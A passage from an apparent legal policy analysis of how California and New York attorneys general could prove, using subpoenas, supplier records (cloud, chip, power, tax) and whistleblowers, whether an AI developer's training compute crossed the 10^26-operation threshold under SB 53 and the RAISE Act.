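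The parties could also agree on a less intrusive way to check the total, such as letting a state expert examine the logs on the developer's premises and take away only the chip-hours, utilization and calculation. That would protect the model's design, but the expert would still need to see enough of it to tell whether the developer had counted every stage.

Legal privilege may be a more effective objection if the company followed Davis Wright Tremaine's advice to carry out an applicability assessment and had a lawyer write it. The lawyer's advice on whether the company is a frontier developer is probably privileged. Attaching the engineers' logs to that advice doesn't make them privileged, and the state can still ask the company how many operations it counted. If the company relies on the assessment to show good faith, it may have to disclose the legal advice.

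### Challenges in federal court

Companies sometimes ask a federal court to block a state investigation because it violates their First Amendment rights. Media Matters, a watchdog group, succeeded against Texas. It had reported that ads for major brands were appearing next to extremist posts on X, and Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton responded by demanding its records. In May 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld an order blocking the demand, because Media Matters was likely to prove that Paxton had retaliated against it for its reporting.

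An AI developer might try the same argument if it had publicly opposed SB 53 or criticized the attorney general. It would need evidence that the criticism caused the investigation. The state could best protect itself by recording in writing, before it issued the subpoena, why it chose that company. It would be especially helpful if the state had applied the same selection method to every developer with similar revenue and computing contracts.

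First Choice Women's Resource Centers, which runs pregnancy centers in New Jersey and opposes abortion, challenged a state subpoena for its donors' names. The lower federal courts considered the case premature because no state court had ordered First Choice to comply. The question before the US Supreme Court was whether First Choice could sue in federal court before such an order. First Choice argued that the demand itself was harmful because donors might stop giving once they knew the state wanted their names.

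A developer would have trouble showing similar harm from a demand for chip-hours and token counts, because disclosing how long its chips ran would not discourage people from associating with it. It would have a much stronger First Amendment argument against requests for its communications with journalists, trade associations or campaign groups. The state does not need those communications to calculate training compute, so it should not request them.

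### Developers outside the state or abroad

California can easily establish jurisdiction over a developer headquartered in San Francisco. New York's jurisdiction over the same company would depend more on the company's activities in the state, such as selling access to its model. The Next Web noted that none of Alabama's 16 requests to OpenAI mentions Alabama consumers or conduct aimed at the state, which gives OpenAI an obvious objection. New York should therefore request information about local customers as well as compute. The answers would also help prove that the RAISE Act applies.

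Section 11184 of the California Government Code requires the state to serve these subpoenas in the same way as a court summons. To question an engineer who lives outside California, the state can ask a court in Sacramento for an order under section 11189. It may also need help from a court where the engineer lives, and a foreign court may refuse.

A foreign developer is easiest to reach if it has a subsidiary in the United States. Alabama's subpoena covers all records in OpenAI's "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are, and a subpoena to the American subsidiary could use the same words. But if the subsidiary only sells the model, and the parent trained it abroad and keeps the logs there, the subsidiary can argue that it has no control over the logs.

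Foreign law can also be an obstacle. China's Data Security Law prohibits organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. The US Supreme Court held in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987) that such laws do not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce evidence. A court deciding whether to do so weighs the foreign government's interest against the need for the records. If the company disobeys the order, penalties for contempt are hard to collect unless it has money or property in the United States.

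A state would have even more trouble investigating a foreign developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download and has no office, customers or staff in the United States. New York might argue that the developer made its model available there, but a court could find that posting a file online is not enough to give the state jurisdiction. If the developer trained on chips rented from an American cloud provider, that provider may be easier to subpoena.

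### How long can a developer hold out?

A company can delay compliance for months or years, even if it eventually loses. In *Lennon v Cuomo*, the trial judge ordered compliance in December 2010, and the appeal court did not uphold the order until 2012. In *Matter of Giardina v. James*, the order came in November 2019, and the New York Appellate Division decided the appeal in 2020. Neither period includes the time between the subpoena and the first court order.

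Complex investigations can take years, as New York's investigation of ExxonMobil did. The state's Attorney General subpoenaed the company in November 2015 to find out whether it had misled investors about the costs of climate change. A year later, the office was still asking a Manhattan court to enforce a subpoena (New York Attorney General, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Compel Compliance*, 2016). The state sued in October 2018 and lost in December 2019, more than four years after it first asked for records.

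A delay of that length would be especially damaging under SB 53. California usually has one year to sue for a statutory penalty owed to the state, and SB 53 does not set a longer deadline. If a developer released a model without a transparency report in March 2026, the state might have to sue by March 2027, although it could argue that the year began only when it could reasonably have discovered the violation. A missing framework is less of a problem, because the developer arguably keeps violating the law until it publishes one. The Unfair Competition Law allows four years. In New York, the limit is normally three years for a statutory penalty and six for a claim under section 63(12).

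The state can ask the developer to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitations period while they negotiate over records. A developer that expects to show it is below the threshold has some reason to agree, since the state may otherwise sue just before the deadline. If the developer refuses, the attorney general may have to sue with incomplete records and get the rest through discovery.

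## What could cloud, chip and power records prove?

While a developer fights a subpoena, an attorney general can seek records from the companies that supplied its computing. Training a model this large takes thousands of chips, bought or rented, and a great deal of electricity, and the sellers keep records of both for billing. Most suppliers have little stake in whether their customer is a frontier developer, so their records are also a good check on the developer's own.

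Nearly all of these records show how much computing the developer could have done. A developer can use the same chips to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and the invoice looks much the same either way.

### What each supplier knows

| Record holder | What its records show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Type and number of chips reserved, chip-hours used, dates, price | Which model the chips worked on, and any computing done elsewhere |
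| Chip or server seller | Chips bought, delivery dates and addresses | Whether the buyer used the chips, resold them or rented them out |
| Data-centre landlord | Space and power leased, move-in date, often the power drawn | What the tenant's servers were doing |
| Electricity utility | Electricity delivered to the site, often hour by hour | Which tenant used it, and for what |
| State tax agency | Cost and purchase date of equipment in a claim for a tax break | How the company used the equipment |

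Cloud providers have the most detailed records. According to Ansari, they already collect chip-hours, chip types, power draw, network traffic and the way the chips were connected, for billing, service improvement and fraud detection. The connections help because training a large model usually takes thousands of closely linked chips, while chips that serve customers can work in small groups. An investigator should ask for usage as well as reservations, because a reservation of 16,000 chips for 90 days comes to about 35 million chip-hours even if the customer never switched them on. Many customers also label their usage by project to divide up their own bills, and a label that includes a model's name would help connect the hours to that model.

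Sellers' records matter most for a developer that owns its chips, since no cloud bill covers those. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed about 1.1 million more to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, and a little-known developer may well be among them. The seller's invoices could show how many chips that developer bought, although a reseller or leasing company may appear as the buyer.

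An investigator can convert electricity into chip-hours by dividing total energy use by the power needed per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt per chip including its share of the building's power. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's New Carlisle site imply about 1.6 kilowatts per chip. Suppose a tenant drew an average of 20 megawatts for 100 days, or 48 million kilowatt-hours. That is 48 million H100 chip-hours by the first ratio and about 31 million by the second. At 40 percent utilization, those chip-hours amount to 6.8 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The investigator would still need to know which chips were in the building, because newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt-hour.

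Tax files are a cruder guide to how many chips a company has. Many states waive sales tax on servers for qualifying data centres, and a company that claims the exemption normally has to document its spending. California counties also tax business equipment each year, using a list of costs that the owner files. If an H100 cost $35,000, $700 million of equipment would be 20,000 chips, but the total might include cooling and networking. Tax agencies generally have to keep these files confidential, so the attorney general may do better to demand the company's own copy.

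### Can the records show what the chips were doing?

Power records can sometimes roughly distinguish training a model from running it for customers. Ansari notes that large training runs draw a distinctive, sustained high level of power. Customer demand for a chatbot usually rises and falls over the day, so hourly meter readings might help to tell them apart. Reinforcement learning undermines this test because the model spends much of that stage generating text, as it does for customers. Ansari also found no published study of how often analysts using power readings mistake other computing for training.

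Software identifies AI training more accurately when it has more kinds of data. Ansari describes classifiers that identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using power data, network traffic and measurements from inside the chips. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against a customer that disguises its work, and accuracy falls when the customer spreads training across several providers.

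Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only which chip-hours went to training, not which model they trained. If a company used 90 million chip-hours for training, the attorney general could not tell from the classifier's results whether one model took them all or three models took 30 million each.

### When do the records rule a crossing out?

Capacity records are most useful for showing that a company did not cross the threshold. An H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at its maximum 16-bit rate, so a developer with fewer than 28 million H100-hours could not have reached 10^26 operations even if every chip ran at that rate the whole time.

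| H100 chip-hours available (16-bit training) | Could the developer have crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Below 28 million | No |
| 28 to 56 million | Only with utilization above 50 percent |
| 56 to 94 million | Yes, with utilization somewhere between 30 and 50 percent |
| Above 94 million | Yes, even at 30 percent, if it spent enough of the hours on one model |

The H100-hour figures in the table halve if the developer trained entirely with 8-bit numbers. A developer that used fewer than 14 million H100 hours therefore could not have crossed the threshold at either precision. An hour on a newer chip can equal more than two H100 hours, so the investigator has to convert the total to H100 hours before using the table.

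The state can clear a company this way only with all the records. Suppose three cloud providers each report 25 million H100 chip-hours for the same customer. Any one of those totals, on its own, would rule out a crossing at 16-bit precision. Together they come to 75 million chip-hours, or 1.07 × 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization. Each provider sees only its own records, so none could have noticed this alone.

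Splitting the first stage of training between distant data centres is awkward because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, since separate groups of chips can generate attempts at different problems. One supplier's records may therefore cover only part of the training, so an attorney general should ask the developer for a sworn list of everyone who supplied it with computing and compare the list with the payments in its accounts. The attorney general should also check affiliates' accounts, because a parent company may have rented the chips.

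An attorney general also needs to choose the date range of the records carefully. If the model started from an earlier one, the developer may have bought the chip-hours to train that earlier model two years before, from a different supplier.

### What more does it take to rule a crossing in?

Suppose a start-up had no product before it released its first model. Its invoices show 60 million H100 chip-hours, and it agrees that it spent all of them on training that model. Those hours come to 8.5 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilization, which is below the threshold, and 1.07 × 10^26 at 50 percent, which is above it. The remaining dispute is whether utilization was above about 47 percent, which the invoices don't show.

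If the provider has a "utilization" figure, it may measure the share of time that a chip was busy, as many monitoring tools do. The chip-time formula needs the chip's arithmetic rate as a share of its maximum. A chip can be busy 95 percent of the time while doing arithmetic at 40 percent of its maximum rate, so an expert who put 95 percent into the formula would get 2.0 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the correct total. The correct figure would normally have to come from the developer's training logs.

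The case is harder to prove against an established company. Suppose its invoices show 200 million chip-hours over a year in which it also served millions of customers. If it used 40 percent of those hours on its largest model, at 40 percent utilization, that model took 1.14 × 10^26 operations. If it used 30 percent, the model took 8.5 × 10^25. At that utilization, the state has to prove a share above about 35 percent to show that the model crossed the threshold, and both the share and the utilization are likely to be in dispute. With a share between 30 and 50 percent and utilization between 35 and 45 percent, the total could be from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26.

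The state could narrow down the share of computing that went to the model. Project labels or separate accounts may divide the bill by project. If the company reserved a block of 20,000 linked chips for five months and gave it up a week after training ended, that record is much better evidence than a yearly total. The state could also use sales records to estimate how much computing customers consumed, then subtract that from the total. The remainder includes experiments and abandoned runs, so it is only an upper limit on the computing used for the model.

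A company with 2 billion chip-hours could have crossed the threshold by spending only 3.5 percent of them on one model. Having that much capacity still does not prove a crossing, since Anthropic reported that most of its 2026 models were below the threshold. The state would need at least one record that ties a large block of chip-hours to one model, and the developer will usually hold that record.

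### Can a supplier refuse?

Nvidia's invoices are in California, but many other useful records are not. Amazon and Microsoft are based in Washington State, and many large data centres are in states such as Virginia and Texas, whose utilities may not do business in California or New York. A state's subpoena is not automatically enforceable outside its borders. Most states have adopted a uniform law that lets a party to a lawsuit exchange its home court's subpoena for a local one, but the law covers subpoenas issued under a court's authority, so it probably doesn't cover an attorney general's investigative subpoena. Before suing, the attorney general could serve a supplier's office in their own state, or ask the attorney general of the supplier's home state to issue a parallel demand.

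Suppliers' contracts usually require them to keep a customer's business confidential. Such a promise cannot defeat a valid subpoena, and many contracts allow disclosures the law requires, often only if the supplier warns the customer first. The supplier may still prefer to wait for a court order, so that it can tell its customer it had no choice. In California, a supplier can wait for an order, as a developer can, which the state's Department of Justice acknowledged in a letter published with the California Law Revision Commission's *Notice of Subpoena* (2025).

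A customer may contest a demand for a third party's records, as ExxonMobil did when New York investigated it. In August 2016, the Attorney General subpoenaed the company's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Exxon had already produced at least a million of its own documents, but it objected that a Texas statute made communications between accountants and clients privileged. PwC took no position on the statute.

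In *People v PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2016), a judge of the Supreme Court, New York County, a trial court, ordered PwC to comply with the subpoena. The judge held that New York applies the privilege law of the place where the trial or discovery proceeding takes place, and New York recognises no accountant-client privilege. The Texas statute would not have helped Exxon anyway, because it exempted court orders that name the client and ask for specific information. The Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously affirmed the order in May 2017, and New York's highest court declined to hear the case that September, as Goldberg (2017) reported in *Top NY Court Won't Take Up Exxon Climate Subpoena Appeal*.

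The ruling would help New York against a developer that relied on another state's privilege to keep its auditor or accountant from answering. It would not settle whether New York can reach a distant supplier, because everyone in the PwC case agreed that the court was the proper forum. The case also did not involve a federal law limiting what the record holder can disclose, and cloud providers are subject to such a law.

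### Does the Stored Communications Act protect cloud records?

The Stored Communications Act is a 1986 federal law that limits what governments can obtain from companies that carry or store other people's electronic communications. It also covers any "remote computing service", which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines as computer storage or processing services provided to the public over an electronic communications system. A company that rents AI chips to anyone who will pay is probably covered, because it provides processing services to the public. The restrictions apply to state agencies as well as federal ones.

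Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, treats a customer's files differently from the provider's records about the customer. Chip-hours, reservations and invoices are most naturally read as records about the customer. A government can require a provider to disclose them if it has a warrant, a special court order or the customer's consent, or under a narrow exception for telemarketing fraud. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, and failing to publish a framework is not a crime. The special order requires facts showing that the records are "relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation", and a civil penalty case is not a criminal investigation.

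A government can still get a short list of customer records with an administrative subpoena authorised by statute, and the investigative subpoenas of both attorneys general probably qualify. The list covers the customer's name and address, telephone and session records, length of service, types of service used, account identifiers, and the "means and source of payment". The payment item would include a bank account number but apparently not the amount paid. Quantity of use is not listed.

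The Act's history supports this strict reading. Until 1994, the government could use an administrative subpoena to obtain any of a provider's records about a customer. Congress removed that option and, in the same law, restricted the special court order to criminal investigations. If a court let an attorney general obtain all billing records with a civil subpoena, it would be restoring a power that Congress removed.

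A more modest argument relies on the words of the list. A cloud provider logs when each rented server starts and stops, and its type. If those details count as "session times and durations" and "types of service utilized", an investigator could calculate chip-hours from them. The provider would reply that Congress added session times in 2001 as the internet's counterpart to telephone connection records, and meant the times when a person was connected. The state's reading fits the words fairly well, but it would turn a list of identifying details into a full record of use, and a court might be reluctant to accept that.

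The state has a better argument if the supplier does not serve the public. SpaceX's computing agreement with Anthropic, for example, looks more like a private deal than a service offered to the public. If a court agreed, the supplier would not be a remote computing service. The developer could argue that the supplier is instead an electronic communication service, the Act's other category, which covers services that let users send and receive messages and need not serve the public. That category seems a poor fit for a data center full of AI chips.

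Chip sellers, utilities, and landlords that provide only space and power fall outside the Act because they do not store or process the developer's data. California limits its special court order for utility records to criminal cases, but the statute lets a utility hand over records voluntarily when law enforcement asks, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*. An attorney general with a civil case would rely on voluntary disclosure or an investigative subpoena.

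A further argument relies on a 2024 California Court of Appeal ruling that Snap and Meta fell outside the Stored Communications Act because they could access and use customers' data for their own business. That reasoning applies poorly to a cloud company that promises not to look at its customers' files. The ruling also may not last, since the digital rights group EFF has urged the California Supreme Court to overturn it.

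### Timing and voluntary help

An attorney general who wants even the short list should ask for it before filing suit. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2000), the FTC had already sued when it sought the identities behind two Netscape email accounts. The federal court in Northern California refused the request because the Act allows a "trial subpoena", and it held that a subpoena for pretrial discovery is not one. The FTC argued that an agency could have obtained the same details with an administrative subpoena, which involves no more supervision by a judge. The court called that argument logical but followed the Act's wording. The decision doesn't bind state courts, but a cloud provider would cite it.

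A sympathetic provider cannot simply volunteer the rest. Section 2702 of the U.S. Code lets it give customer records to a government only in certain cases, such as when the customer consents or an emergency threatens someone's life. The same section lets it give them to "any person other than a governmental entity", in the words of an older text of the Code. The Act would therefore let a provider show a customer's chip-hours to an investor or a researcher but not to the attorney general, though its contract with the customer would probably forbid both.

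The provider must preserve records for 90 days if a government asks, and a renewed request extends this by another 90. The state can make the request without a judge's approval or any proof, so it could send one to every likely supplier on the first day. But 180 days may not be enough if the developer litigates, as Exxon did for more than a year over PwC's files.

### What does California's privacy statute add?

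Under the California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), a state agency generally needs a warrant to compel a service provider to disclose any information about a communication or about the use of an electronic communication service. The law firm ZwillGen's guide, *8 Things to Know About CalECPA*, points out that the statute also covers providers that serve only other businesses, so a supplier could fall outside the federal Act and still be subject to CalECPA.

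However, CalECPA makes an exception for civil cases. Section 1546.1, as posted on LegiScan, allows a subpoena if the state is not investigating a crime and no other state or federal law prohibits the demand. The federal Act prohibits a subpoena to a public cloud for chip-hours, so the exception doesn't apply there. It would probably allow a subpoena to a private supplier outside the federal Act.

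Federal law also includes payment details in the short list, but CalECPA's definition of "subscriber information" leaves them out. ZwillGen concludes that California agencies need a warrant for them. That seems right for criminal investigations but too broad for civil ones, where the exception should apply because federal law expressly permits the subpoena.

In a letter to the California Law Revision Commission, EFF argued that the state constitution requires a warrant even for a subscriber's name, citing *People v. Chapman*, a 1984 case about an unlisted telephone number. It also argued that the government needs a warrant or court order for anything beyond basic subscriber information, even in civil investigations. The Commission's staff thought EFF's reading of the law "more restrictive than the wider understanding". The text of the federal Act does support EFF on billing records. EFF's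 constitutional argument is weaker here, because a corporation renting 20,000 chips has less claim to privacy than a person with an unlisted number.

CalECPA separately protects information stored on or generated by an electronic device, which would include a server. The state can still demand that information from the device's authorised possessor, such as a cloud company that owns its servers. A landlord whose tenant brought its own servers is probably not an authorised possessor, but it can hand over readings from its own power meters.

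California does not currently require the state to notify a customer when it serves an investigative subpoena on the customer's cloud provider, and federal law requires no notice for the short list of account records. In *State and Local Agency Access to Electronic Communications* (2025), the California Law Revision Commission recommended requiring notice to customers, except in pretrial investigations. An attorney general could therefore learn which accounts a developer has and who pays for them before the developer knows of the inquiry, unless the provider alerts the developer.

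### Getting cloud records through the customer

Those account details mainly help the state know what to demand from the developer. The Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider can disclose, but it does not protect the customer's own copies. A developer can normally download its invoices and a detailed usage report from its cloud account, and an investigative subpoena can require it to do so. If the state already knows that the developer has accounts with three providers, it can easily spot a response that covers only two.

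The state can also ask the developer to consent to disclosure, so that the provider sends the records directly and nobody at the developer can edit them first. If the developer refuses, a court may be able to pressure it. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), the city argued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan that the Act completely barred the production of officials' text messages held by an outside company. The court told the plaintiff to demand the messages from the city instead, since it controlled them and could get them from the company. A developer has similar control over its cloud billing records.

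An outside auditor is another possible source. To check a developer's accounts, it may have collected cloud contracts, invoices, lists of chips, and the company's own division of computing costs between research and serving customers. Supplier records lack this division, but accountants prepare it for financial reporting, and it may not separate one model from another. The auditor is not a computing service, so the Stored Communications Act does not apply to it, and under the PwC ruling New York could enforce a subpoena for its files.

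None of this helps much against a foreign developer that has no American office or auditor and rents chips from an American cloud company. A state attorney general can subpoena the cloud company, but the Act protects foreign customers' records too. Without the customer's consent, a civil investigator could probably learn the developer's name, the date it opened the account and the bank account it paid from, but not how many chip-hours it used.

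## What can insiders disclose, and are they protected?

An engineer who worked on a training run could tell an attorney general which run produced the released model, which cluster it ran on, and which file records the total compute. Supplier records may never show these facts. The engineer may also know about later stages of training that outsiders miss. A finance analyst may have broken down the computing bill by model, and a manager may have seen the slide used to seek the board's approval for the run.

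Speaking up can cost insiders money. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. No insider is publicly known to have reported a developer for crossing the compute threshold, so the protections below are untested in such a case.

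### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code, beginning at section 1107. Section 1107.1 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also prohibits contracts and policies that prevent such reports. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals such a violation or danger.

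An employee who reports on compute would normally allege a violation. Crossing the threshold is legal, so the employee should also identify something the company then failed to do, such as publish a transparency report.

The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. Journalists are not on the list. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, found it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. California's seems the better reading, because the same section lets employees use the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

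If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Suppose an engineer calls the hotline and the company fires her two weeks later, blaming a reorganization. She must first show that the call was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing, perhaps with a manager's email that mentions it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have cut her job anyway. A list of job cuts that predates the call would help the company. The court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It can also issue a temporary order against the retaliation, and the order stays in force while the company appeals.

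The fine for retaliation is small. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation and expects an employee's own lawsuit to be the better deterrent.

### Do the people who run the clusters count?

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities plainly qualifies, but may not know how many operations the training took. The people who know the number may fall outside the definition.

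LawAI describes a broad and a narrow reading of the definition. On the broad reading, anyone who works on information security could qualify, because one type of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. An engineer who controls access to the cluster and its saved checkpoints would then have a good claim. One who only schedules jobs would have a weaker one, and the finance analyst probably has none. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or even just the part that handles catastrophic risk.

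Contractors are excluded on either reading, although LawAI thinks that some who work full-time for one company could argue that they are really employees.

### Protection that depends on the disputed fact

Section 1107.1 binds only a frontier developer. Suppose a covered employee calculates a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, reports the company for having no framework, and loses the job. At trial, the company's logs show 9.4 × 10^25. The employee's belief may have been reasonable, but the company was never a frontier developer, so it can argue that section 1107.1 did not apply.

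The employee can reply that a report of an SB 53 violation always assumes the company is a frontier developer, so it makes little sense to protect reasonable mistakes about the violation but not about the company's status. This is a good argument, and SB 53's instruction to construe it liberally supports it. But a court could still side with the company, because the section begins "A frontier developer shall not" and applies the reasonable-cause test only to what the information discloses.

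The problem could affect many workers. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, so an employee of another company might have had to prove the employer's training compute to win a retaliation case. The employee could demand the logs in discovery and might get better evidence than the Attorney General had. A temporary order should be easier to get, because a judge needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred.

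A company that considers itself below the threshold will probably not have set up the internal reporting system that SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. That system must accept anonymous reports and provide monthly updates to the employee who made the report. The company is also unlikely to have given its staff the notice of their rights that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer.

### How far do older laws fill the gaps?

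Three older laws protect more people than SB 53 does, and none of them depends on whether the employer is a frontier developer.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main gap in a compute case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California Labor Code, section 1107.1) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, and danger from catastrophic risks | May require proof that the employer crossed the threshold |
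| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Suspected violations of any law | Exception for trade secrets |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and many individual contractors | Suspected violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Usually requires an attempt to warn the employer first |
| Federal trade-secret immunity (18 U.S.C. section 1833(b)) | Any individual | Suspected violations of law | Does not prevent dismissal |

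Section 1102.5 solves most of the circularity problem. It protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for staff who are not covered employees. The employee who was wrong about the 9.4 × 10^25 run could therefore still win, as could an engineer who only schedules jobs. The burden of proof shifts to the employer as it does under SB 53.

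SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to notify covered employees of their rights. A company breaks the law if it has crossed the threshold, employs someone responsible for safety incidents and has given no notice, even if it has released nothing. Its staff can report that violation.

However, section 1102.5 does not protect employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets or of communications with the company's lawyers. Developers treat parameter and token counts as trade secrets and might claim the same for total compute. SB 53's own section has no such exception, so it can still matter whether the engineer is a covered employee.

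The federal immunity that Congress enacted in 2016 partly fills this gap. It protects people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gave the Attorney General a token count for that purpose should not lose a trade-secret lawsuit over it. The company might still fire the engineer or sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The immunity also does not excuse breaking into restricted files.

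An engineer can reduce these risks by reporting what the company failed to do, which training run was involved, and where the records are. The state can then subpoena the parameter and token counts from the company.

### New York relies on its general law

The RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower protections of its own, so whistleblowers would have to rely on section 740. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 omitted the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. There is no sign that the March 2026 rewrite restored them.

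An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to report their total training compute costs to the Attorney General every year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. These figures wouldn't have given the number of operations, but an investigator could have used them to decide which companies to question.

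Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* calls California's law the "high-water mark" among the states. New York's law seems better for whistleblowers reporting on compute because it covers many contractors and former employees. It normally requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to the state. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe it would lead to the destruction of evidence, which is a real concern when engineers can delete old checkpoints and logs.

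Workers generally have to rely on the law of the state where they work. An engineer at a Texas data center may not be able to use California's or New York's protections, even if the developer is headquartered in San Francisco.

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert urging AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. The alert named no company, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In November, James announced a unit called ASSET, whose duties will include enforcing the developer requirements that take effect in January, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Until those requirements take effect, a tip would have to allege a breach of some other law.

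### Has Congress passed an AI whistleblower law?

As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have passed an AI whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, and noted that the amendment also covered contractors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that three broader AI bills were also still proposals on 4 December.

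Grassley's bill would let a worker who suffered retaliation get the job back with double back pay. It would also bar agreements that force such disputes into private arbitration. SB 53 permits these agreements. But the bill may add little to a state compute case. Legisletter lists Congress, the Justice Department and the worker's boss as the people a worker could warn, but not state attorneys general.

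### Did late amendments weaken SB 53?

The bill lost some of its protections shortly before it passed. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists recent amendments that removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, dropped independent audits, and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

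Luskin called the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" and criticized the exclusion of contractors, consultants and external auditors. Luskin's other main objection was that the law sets too high a bar for a catastrophic risk, but an employee reporting a missing framework can avoid that problem by alleging a violation instead of a danger. The exclusion of contractors matters more in a compute case, because an outside technician may know exactly how long a cluster ran. The law also doesn't specify back pay or damages.

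The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, is not known to have answered these criticisms directly. In the floor analysis, he said the bill would ban retaliation and give employees an anonymous internal channel, but he did not explain why contractors had lost protection. Anthropic, which supported the bill, described the protections as "clear". Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill went too far because existing law already protected employees who reported violations. They were largely right about employees who report on compute, but existing California law did not cover contractors either.

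No official figures yet show how many people have used the new law. California's Attorney General must publish an annual report on disclosures by covered employees beginning on 1 January 2027, with only anonymized and aggregated information. If the report counts only covered employees, it could omit a disclosure by an engineer who relied on section 1102.5.

### From a tip to a subpoena

A detailed tip should meet either state's low standard for an investigative subpoena, so an attorney general can act on it even if it falls well short of the proof needed at trial.

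Suppose an engineer reports that the released model was trained on a cluster in Texas under a project called "Heron", and that the finance team keeps a running total of the project's compute in a spreadsheet. The state can first send a preservation letter, then request the spreadsheet and the project's scheduler logs. The developer would have trouble calling that request too broad, and the state would know if the response left out Heron.

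Such a precise request could also reveal who talked. LawAI warns that SB 53 sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for reports to the Attorney General, although the law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The state could protect the source by requesting the same records for every large project.

### From a tip to evidence

At trial, the state must authenticate each document by offering enough evidence that it is what the state claims. This is difficult with an anonymously uploaded spreadsheet. If the developer later produces the same spreadsheet in response to a subpoena, the state can cite that as evidence that it is genuine. Otherwise, an engineer who worked with the file could testify to what it is.

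The rule against hearsay also generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. The state could not use an anonymous call saying "we used 1.2 × 10^26 operations" to prove that figure. An engineer could testify about work they did or saw, such as starting the run on 20,000 chips, but to prove what a file says, a court would normally want the file itself instead of the engineer's memory of it.

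Automatically generated computer logs are easier to use as evidence because California courts do not treat them as a person's statement, so the hearsay rule does not apply. A total that an analyst typed into a spreadsheet is hearsay, but courts admit it as a business record if the company made it in the ordinary course of business, it was made near the time of the events, and a witness can explain how it was made. A summary that an engineer wrote for the Attorney General would not qualify as a business record.

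New York and California may treat staff messages differently. Since the end of 2021, New York has admitted an employee's statement against the employer if the employee made it while working there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job. California generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company. An engineer's chat message that the run had passed 10^26 would therefore be easier to use in New York.

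Receiving privileged documents can damage the state's case. If an insider sends the state a company lawyer's memo on whether SB 53 applies, the privilege still belongs to the company. Under *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), a California lawyer who receives an obviously privileged document must stop reading once that is clear and notify the other side. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Rico* used the document instead, and the court disqualified them and their experts. An attorney general should tell insiders not to send messages from the company's lawyers, and have someone outside the case team screen whatever arrives.

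## Would a compute estimate stand up in court?

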